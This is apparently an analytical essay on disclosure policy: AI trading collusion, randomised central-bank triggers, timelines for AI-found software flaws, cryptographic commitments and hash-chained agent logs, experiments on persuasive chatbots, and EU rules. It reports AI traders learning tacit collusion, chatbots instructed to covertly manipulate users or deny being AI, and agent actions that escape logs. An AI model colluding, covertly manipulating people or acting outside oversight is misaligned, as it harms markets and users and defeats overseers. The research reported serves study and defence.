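Brunnermeier's other proposals concern markets in which AI programs trade with one another. Both he and Rajan cite research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who found that AI traders can learn to coordinate without being instructed to. According to Rajan, programs that used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that estimates each action's long-run reward, learned trigger-price strategies. Under these strategies, each trader holds back so that all of them earn more. If the price moves past a certain level, which suggests that one of them has stopped holding back, the others respond by trading aggressively. No trader has to send a message, so a prosecutor may find no evidence of an agreement.

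This kind of collusion depends on quick, detailed information, so regulators have a reason to publish less. Suppose each trader earns 10 a round by colluding, 18 a round by cheating until the others notice, and 4 a round after that. Each trader values a round at 90% of the one before.

| Rounds before the others notice | Value of cheating | Value of colluding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 100 |
| 5 | 97 | 100 |
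| 6 | 106 | 100 |

If cheating takes six rounds to show up in the public data, it is profitable and the collusion should break down. Brunnermeier suggests less detailed public data feeds, frequent batch auctions and random clearing times, all of which make it harder to see who cheated and to retaliate quickly. Honest traders would lose information too. Regulators would still need confidential access to the complete record, especially if they adopted his other suggestion of holding firms liable for collusive outcomes without proof of intent.

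Rajan expects differences between AI systems to make coordination harder. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about traders, who have a stronger reason to converge than poets do because they all want profit. Both economists cite work by Anand and colleagues. In Brunnermeier's summary, they found that Q-learning programs coordinate more than language models do. He would consider requiring a mix of designs.

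He also proposes separate markets, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast AI trading. If the AI market broke down, people could keep trading in the slow one, and regulators could switch off the AI market without stopping all trade. But on normal days each market would have fewer buyers and sellers. The slow market would also need a way to keep out AI agents that trade through a person's account.

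### The cost of a random decision

Neither Brunnermeier nor Danielsson and his co-authors estimate what randomisation would cost, but the rescue example gives a rough idea. The chance of a rescue has to be below 20% to deter the gamble, so suppose the central bank sets it at 10%. Some crises will still happen through bad luck, and in nine out of ten of those, the random draw will require the bank to allow a £200 billion collapse that it could have prevented for £50 billion. On average, this costs £135 billion more per crisis than always stepping in. The bank would be strongly tempted to ignore the draw, and traders who expected it to do so would take the gamble.

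Randomising the details of support does much less harm. If the trigger is equally likely to be a fall of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% or 12%, help comes at most four percentage points later than it would with a fixed trigger of 8%. But randomising the trigger also gives less protection against manipulation. A trader who can push the price down by 10% sets off the purchases three times out of five, and one who can push it down by 12% always does.

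Randomness is easiest to defend when an unlucky draw does little harm. An honest bank that BoB picks for a random inspection loses a few days' work, but a sound bank that is randomly denied an emergency loan may fail while an identical competitor survives. Daníelsson and colleagues expect programmed randomness to raise "thorny legal issues". A random trigger for a whole market avoids some of this unfairness because it applies to everyone at once.

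### Checking a secret draw

Outsiders can check frequent draws by comparing the results with the announced odds. That won't work for crisis support, because at one crisis every 43 years, collecting ten results would take more than four centuries. The central bank could instead publish a cryptographic commitment, this time to a number rather than an agent's files.

The bank can use two random numbers to choose among the five possible triggers, from 8% to 12%. It secretly picks a number from 0 to 4 at random, say 3, and publishes a commitment to it. A public lottery then produces another number from 0 to 4, say 4. The bank adds the two to get 7, divides by 5 and keeps the remainder, 2. It adds this to 8, so the trigger is a fall of 10%. Traders can't work out the trigger because they don't know the bank's number. The bank couldn't have chosen the result because it committed to its number before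 the lottery. Once the trigger is no longer in use, the bank reveals the 3 and anyone can check the calculation.

The bank has to include a long random string in the commitment, because otherwise a trader could try all five numbers and see which one matches the code. It also has to pick its own number by a truly random method, or an AI that has seen earlier numbers might guess the next one.

The method can't stop officials who know the trigger from trading on it or telling a friend. It also can't force the bank to act on the number it drew, but if prices fall by 10% and the bank does nothing, revealing the number will show everyone whether it should have acted.

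## Software flaws found by AI: telling the public after the repair

Security researchers who find a software flaw tell whoever maintains the software, wait for a repair, and then tell the public, much as a central bank can safely reveal a secret trigger once it is no longer in use. AI has upset this routine by finding flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared.

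### Why a repair can help attackers

A repair, or patch, protects only the people who have installed it. Announcing the flaw tells attackers what to look for on unpatched computers. Publishing the patch without an explanation is safer, but attackers can still see which part of the program needed changing.

Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so a repair can become public before users can install it. In February 2026, Malcolm looked for the repair of a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*). He found what seemed to be the repair in the public code, but the latest release dated from September 2025 and did not include it.

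Users also take time to install a patch. Suppose a million computers run a program, and every ten days half of those without the patch install it. After 30 days 125,000 computers are still exposed, and after 45 days about 44,000. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm in cybersecurity to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

The operator of an AI agent that repairs software should disclose what the agent did before disclosing why. Users need the patch immediately, but until most of them have installed it, the operator can withhold the part of the log that explains what the flaw would let an attacker do.

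### Private notice, then a deadline

The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, sets a deadline for a repair, and then publishes. Maintainers typically get 90 days, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter periods for flaws it reports from January 2027:

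| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

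A publication deadline puts pressure on maintainers to repair a flaw. A repair takes the maintainer time, while most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw falls on users, so a maintainer without a deadline may put the work off indefinitely. Publication also lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

The argument for longer secrecy is that publishing an unrepaired flaw puts users at risk because of the maintainer's delay. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Some repairs are also slow for good reasons. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws in the specifications that define how internet programs communicate.

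A finder who sets a deadline has much the same problem as a central bank that threatens to refuse a rescue. Carrying out the threat hurts bystanders, so the finder is tempted to wait, and maintainers who expect this have less reason to hurry. In November 2026 Anthropic had still not published some serious flaws that had passed its 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already remained unrepaired past a deadline three times as long.

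Anthropic's main reason for the change is rediscovery. When one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says this is happening more often but gives no figure, so the weekly chances below are only illustrations:

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw in any one week | Chance within 30 days | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 20% | 48% |

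If AI has raised the weekly chance from 1% to 5%, keeping a flaw secret for 30 days is now riskier than keeping it secret for 90 days used to be. But a shorter deadline reduces the danger only if it makes maintainers work faster. If the repair takes 90 days anyway, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker 60 days to use the flaw.

### Anthropic's public ledger

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives other organisations access to Mythos so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

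| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries and found 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The other entries were duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between early September and November. It isn't clear why the ledger marks so many fewer flaws as fixed than the 629 that Anthropic reports.

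Not all of the 4,866 flaws are cases of neglect. More than half of the reports first appeared in the ledger after VulnCheck's September count, so many maintainers had probably had them for less than 90 days. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Still, the backlog has grown. The Next Web reported 97 patched flaws in May, so if the figures are comparable, the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled in under six months, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

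Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself entered twice. VulnCheck therefore seems to misread a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) has better evidence of rediscovery, listing 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them.

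Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that are still secret.

### When finding outruns repair

Suppose a project receives 40 genuine reports on the same day and can repair three flaws a week. With a 90-day deadline, it repairs 38 in time and two become public unrepaired, while with a 30-day deadline it repairs only 12 and the other 28 become public. A shorter deadline can't speed up repairs if the maintainer is already working at full speed.

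Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. This is sensible, but it moves the wait to the period before the report, when no deadline applies. The Fed must by law name its borrowers about two years after the loan, so it can't choose when the delay begins, whereas Anthropic can because its deadline starts only when it reports a flaw. It acknowledges that it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed, so a "30-day" flaw may have been secret for much longer. The ledger does give the discovery date once the maintainer has the report, which helps outsiders estimate the full delay.

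Maintainers also have to work out which reports are genuine. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's tally, he rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Across all projects, 3,225 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to those.

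The new policy also makes severity ratings more important. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Which rating Anthropic uses could therefore decide whether many maintainers get 30 days or 45.

Another option is to tell more people in confidence before telling the public. Anthropic's partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which could keep a finding from other organisations using the same software. Anthropic later let them share findings more widely, as financial regulators had privately urged, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

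### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

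They did disclose that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

A 30-day deadline would make little sense here. One maintainer can patch an ordinary flaw, but replacing a widely used algorithm takes work by thousands of organisations, and Britain's target for its most important systems is the end of 2030. The statement gives those organisations instructions without showing attackers where to look. Its main drawback is the lack of a date for publishing the rest, so nobody knows how long the public will have to rely on the companies' word.

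Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided some outside confirmation. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC has no AI model to promote, so its confirmation adds some support to the companies' claims, but it is not a wholly independent source because it learned of the discovery from the American government through classified channels.

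Saying so little caused some confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on newer encryption. Two days later the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries affecting encryption already in use, without saying whether they were connected to that research. The discoveries were unrelated to it, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Anthropic does not keep all such work secret, and earlier in the year it described in detail two other cryptographic findings, neither of which affected any system in use.

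### Proving later what a secret record contained

The joint statement gives outsiders no way to check, years from now, what the companies knew in December 2026. A cryptographic commitment, like the one a central bank could make to its secret trigger, would have allowed this without revealing the weaknesses. The companies would add a long random string to their record and put the result through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to find two documents with the same code. The companies would then publish the code somewhere they couldn't later alter it. When secrecy was no longer needed, they would release the record and the random string, and anyone could recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

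Anthropic already publishes a ledger of codes for software flaws it has not revealed. It makes each code by running the hash function SHA-3-512 on a file that contains the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description and other details. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about the flaw, the public sees only the code and a date. After the report, the public also sees the severity and discovery date, and after the deadline it sees the project and the type of flaw. Anthropic does not list a random string, which would make the file harder to guess, among the contents, but a long technical description would already be very hard to guess word for word.

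An outsider can prove only that a commitment's code existed when somebody first saved a copy of it, and Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the code.

Commitments also let people choose which predictions to reveal. A dishonest forecaster could commit to one prediction that a share will rise and another that it will fall, then reveal only the correct one. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a code, so outsiders can count the codes whose contents it never reveals. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders can't check whether the flaw was real. More than 30,000 of the possible flaws have no entry.

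The codes themselves are probably still secure despite the December discoveries, because ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards that the companies say are unaffected, uses SHA-3-512.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An agent that takes thousands of actions needs a way to protect their order as well as their contents. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it. The table shows this with a toy rule: multiply the previous code by 3, add the new payment, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. In the example, the operator later changes the second payment from $30 to $20.

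| Entry | True payment | Code | Altered payment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 12 | $12 | 12 |
| 2 | $30 | 66 | $20 | 56 |
| 3 | $7 | 11 | $7 | 78 |

Anyone who saved the final code, 11, can tell that the log has changed. With the toy rule the operator could easily adjust the third payment to get back to 11, but a real hash function makes that impractical. The chain is of little use if nobody outside saved a code, because the operator could then recompute every code after the change. A digital signature shows who approved the log but doesn't solve this problem if the operator holds the signing key.

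These protections add little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls it was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice, although a trader competing over milliseconds might. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its signatures use Ed25519, an older method that is not one of the post-quantum standards, so operators will eventually have to replace it.

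A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries, and it can't show actions that nobody recorded. If an agent can also send payments without going through Aegis, those payments leave no gap in the chain. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a record may not distinguish a step that never happened from one the system failed to record. They suggest marking the start and end of each stage, which would reveal a stage that stopped partway but not one that ran entirely outside the log.

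Missing details in a log can be as damaging as missing entries. If a rule requires human approval for payments above $1,000 and the log has no field for approvals, a complete list of payments won't show whether the agent obeyed the rule. An investigator can't easily fill such gaps afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in agents' text. Without ordinary logs, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent, but only 22–24% in a harder test without any agent identifiers. The method also can't check whether an agent followed a rule.

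The best check on omissions from an agent's log is a record the operator doesn't control. An auditor can compare a payment agent's log with bank statements, or a repair agent's log with the reports maintainers received. Even a regulator with a legal right to the log would need those outside records.

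## Chatbots that must reveal their persuasive aim

When a campaign uses a chatbot to change people's minds, hiding that aim benefits the campaign rather than the people the chatbot talks to, unlike hiding a software flaw until it is repaired, which protects users from attackers. Two experiments in 2026 measured how much influence a chatbot loses when people learn its aim.

### An AI label and a statement of purpose

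For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults. Each person rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot about it, and then rated it again. The researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-5.6, to argue with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Chatbots had been fairly persuasive on these 60 policies in an earlier study, so the shifts in ratings are probably larger than they would be on a typical issue.

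People saw one of three things before and during the chat:

| What people saw | Number of people | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label, which is roughly what European law has required since August 2026, made no measurable difference. It added little to what people already knew. In the group without a label, 98% said afterwards they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label they had never seen.

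The third group saw a card saying "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and revealed that it had been told to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which card each reader had seen, so the difference came from the readers. Those in the third group reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it in the chat, about twice the share in the other groups. About a fifth couldn't recall the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who took it in, compared with 6.8 points for the whole group.

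The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was instructed to hide that aim. A campaign that dropped this instruction would have less to disclose and might lose less influence. But everyone in the study had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. Real voters who read such a card could close the window without chatting, and the chatbot would then have no influence on them.

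### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings that appear while the manipulation is happening. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking big financial risks. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM displayed a warning after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

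People's belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it. Trust was also lower with DISARM. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the chatbot had good intentions, people gave an average of 5.0 without DISARM and 3.5 with it. Those with DISARM also found the advice more biased. Their opinion of the chatbot's ability fell less than their opinion of its ethics, which is reasonable, since a manipulative adviser can be very capable.

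DISARM's live warnings reduced the shift by 78%, compared with about half for the card in the British study, but this doesn't show that live warnings work better than a card. The chatbot's aim in the DISARM study was harmful, which gave people more reason to resist once they knew it. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so the warnings may have reduced the manipulation itself as well as its effect.

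Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim in its plan, and the interface took DISARM's tags from that choice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, but two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels showed almost no agreement with theirs. Warnings this detailed therefore depend on access to the reasons in an agent's log, and an operator who wanted to manipulate people could avoid recording any. A card that states the overall aim can be written from the agent's instructions alone.

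### Cooperation with a known bot

An AI label should matter more when people would otherwise take the AI for a human. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

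In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot, and about half were misinformed about which it was. Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. But bots drew more cooperation than humans only when people thought the bots were human. When people knew they were playing a bot, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower, and it stayed lower even after 50 rounds with a cooperative bot. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

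Disclosure seems to have hurt the people it informed, because those who cooperated more also tended to earn more. The people informed might have preferred not to know. But a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen.

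Later research suggests that this "machine penalty" is real but depends on the situation. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less generous and helpful towards artificial partners, but showed no clear difference in trust or in strategic economic games. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the penalty.

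The evidence on groups is also mixed. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few undercover bots that always cooperate can make a group more cooperative, while groups with identifiable bots do no better than groups of humans. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that labelling one member as an AI had no detectable effect when people saw only the group's combined contributions. A label may matter less when nobody can tell which member did what.

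Conversation may remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. Against the AI, people cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated slightly more with the AI than with a human, although the gap faded in later games. By design, participants knew when they were playing an AI, so the study doesn't measure the penalty directly. It does suggest that a partner known to be an AI can win cooperation by saying what it will do and then doing it.

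### Nudges that people know about

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives. For example, an employer might enroll employees in a pension by default and let them opt out. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "work best in the dark". If that were true, disclosing them would remove their effect, as it did with the chatbot.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 23 publications in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* and found no loss of effectiveness from disclosure. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared under some corrections for publication bias and in the studies that also had a group without any nudge. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two studies took place in the field, so the finding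 may not extend to other nudges or to choices with serious consequences.

Defaults probably still work after they are disclosed because people still have reasons to accept them. An employee who learns why pension enrollment is automatic still has to fill in a form to leave, and may also take the default as sensible advice. A persuasive chatbot depends more on the listener's trust in its choice of facts, and learning that it aims to persuade gives the listener a reason to trust that choice less.

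### The publicity test

In *Nudge*, which popularized nudging, Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's test that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. One reason is that such a policy will cause embarrassment if it comes out. The more important reason is respect, because a government that relies on people's ignorance treats them as things to manage. Sunstein argues elsewhere that nudges are generally transparent, so most should pass the test.

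The test allows some secrets. An inspector can defend choosing firms by a hidden coin toss, even to the firms themselves, because they can accept the rule without knowing the result. A campaign would have a harder time defending an instruction for its chatbot to hide its persuasive aim from voters. If the chatbot stops influencing voters once they learn that aim, its influence depended on their not knowing it.

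When voters discount a chatbot's arguments after reading its instructions, disclosure has worked as intended, unlike when it lets a rival trade ahead of a fund and take the fund's money. The drop from 13.1 to 6.3 points roughly measures how much of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its instructions.

It can be reasonable to be less persuaded after reading the card, even though every group saw the same facts, because true facts chosen by an advocate can be weaker evidence. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of working, and a study of it comes out favourable 80% of the time if the policy works and 40% if it doesn't. A randomly chosen study that turns out favourable raises the chance that the policy works to 67%. If an advocate looked at three independent studies and would have shown any favourable one, the same study raises the chance only to 56%.

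People in the British study judged the campaign more leniently than a strict publicity test would. The full disclosure lowered their rating of its methods from about 4.8 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, still slightly above the midpoint. They also supported somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign but were hardly any angrier.

### Correcting false beliefs

Disclosure is harder to justify when the chatbot has a good aim. Suppose a health service uses one to talk people out of a false belief about a vaccine. If announcing the aim halves the effect, applying the publicity test will leave some people with a belief that could make them ill.

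Disclosing the use of AI seems to do little to reduce such a chatbot's persuasiveness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs to a similar degree whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

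Those studies disclosed what the speaker was, which is easier than disclosing its aim. The best evidence on disclosing aims is the 6.3-point shift that remained after the full card, which even disclosed an order to conceal. A health service would have no such order to disclose, and its aim might be more welcome than a political campaign's. Among the nudges that worked especially well when disclosed, some openly asked people to help the researchers. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that said it was meant to correct a false belief, so disclosing that aim could reduce the chatbot's effect by anything from nothing to more than half.

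A chatbot deployed with good intentions can also make inaccurate arguments. In the earlier study from which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their instructions, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Current models may be more accurate, but people who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them have a reason to check its claims. The health service should therefore state its aim and accept some loss of effect. Hiding the aim would be easier to justify if disclosure removed most of the benefit, but experiments so far haven't shown that it does.

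### Why the warning can't wait

A fund can publish its trades after the last purchase because the danger has passed by then. A persuasive chatbot influences people during the conversation, so later disclosure may come too late. If a campaign publishes the chatbot's instructions a month afterward, the listener may already have voted, bought the product or repeated the argument to friends.

The DISARM study gives some evidence that a late warning works less well than an early one. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's manipulation and its hidden aim. People who had gone without warnings then rated its advice much lower than before, but still higher than people who had used DISARM did. The study didn't measure their beliefs again after the explanation, so it can't show how much of the 15.3-point shift would have lasted. A very short delay may be harmless, since DISARM's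 warning came only after the third reply.

Reporting totals doesn't help the listener either. If a campaign reports that its chatbots held 40,000 persuasive conversations last month, people still can't tell whether the chatbot they are talking to now is trying to persuade them. The report could also make them suspicious of every chatbot, including those with no hidden aim.

The chatbot is also a poor choice to deliver the warning. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) argues that AI systems should always say they are AI when asked, partly because a phone call has no screen for a label. But in the paper's tests, chatbots admitted to being AI much less often when playing a role, and almost never under some instructions to deny it. Instructions could presumably make a chatbot hide its persuasive aim too. Where there is a screen, the warning should appear outside the conversation,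 as it did in both experiments.

Delayed and aggregated disclosures are more useful to a regulator checking the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose relies on the operator's word, and they want it to be binding and open to audit. A regulator with the full logs could compare the stated aim with the actual instructions some weeks later. It could also use totals to see whether the chatbot told older voters more falsehoods than younger ones, which no single listener could notice.

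## European law on automated decisions: who may read the log

A chatbot's users and its regulator need different information at different times, and European law already sets who may read which records of many automated decisions, and when. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, whose software decides which posts and products to remove. The AI Act covers AI systems more generally and sets strict rules for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or help the police.

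### One removal, five readers

Suppose an online marketplace's software removes a listing for a toy because it judges the toy unsafe. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), different readers can see different parts of the record:

| Reader | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | The decision and the reasons for it | By the time the removal takes effect |
| Anyone, in a public database | A copy of the reasons without personal data | Soon after the decision |
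| Anyone, in the platform's reports | Totals, and estimated error rates for automated moderation | Every year, or every six months for the largest platforms |
| Vetted researchers | Data they need to study risks to society | After a regulator approves their request |
| Regulators | Data, and explanations of how the algorithms work | On request |

The last two rows apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

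The seller's copy is a statement of reasons. It must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service that the listing broke, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that all hosting services must give their users these statements, but only online platforms have to send copies to the public database.

Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, reveal who funds them, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. The largest platforms must also publish a yearly independent audit. They may cut confidential passages from the public version if they send regulators the full text and their reasons for each omission. This rule is useful because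 it lets someone outside the company judge whether the secrecy is justified.

### No reasons for spammers

The duty to give reasons does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. This means mass advertising that manipulates the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. A spammer who posted 1,000 versions of an advert and received a statement of reasons for each removal could use those statements to work out what the platform's filter catches.

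Under the exception, the spammer is not told why content was removed, but can still see which versions disappeared and learn from that, much as a bank could find a supervisor's secret limit by trial and error. Withholding reasons therefore slows this learning but does not stop it.

The spam exemption also harms honest users, because the platform itself decides what counts as spam. A small business that the filter mistakes for a spammer may get no explanation. The platform doesn't have to send the decision to the public database either, so outsiders can't easily count such mistakes.

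### What 21 million reasons a day reveal

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms made 43% of the decisions described in these statements entirely by automated means.

That percentage is a poor guide to any particular platform. An independent monthly summary, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces account for most of the volume. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. If a social network that files 1% of all statements raised its automated share from 40% to 80%, the overall figure would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

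Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had improved transparency somewhat, but that its design left platforms too much discretion over what to reveal. Trujillo and colleagues (2025) compared the first 100 days of entries from eight large social media platforms with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. They could find these inconsistencies only because there were two public records to compare.

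Since July 2025 platforms have had to use more standardised categories, but the most common violation in the database is still "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Entries also don't include the post or product itself, so a researcher could notice that a marketplace suddenly removed twice as many toys but couldn't tell whether the toys were dangerous. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 study, examines what the database lets outsiders observe.

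Users can ask an independent dispute body to look at the content. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 52% rate can't be assumed to hold for all removals. Some reversals may also be default rulings, which a dispute body can make in the user's favor if the platform doesn't supply the content.

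### Logs and registers under the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that investigators can trace what happened. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act with this year's amendments marked, contains the main rules. The company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulators can demand the logs, the technical documentation and the data used to train the system. They can see the source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

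People assessed by a system don't get the log, but for many high-risk uses they can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

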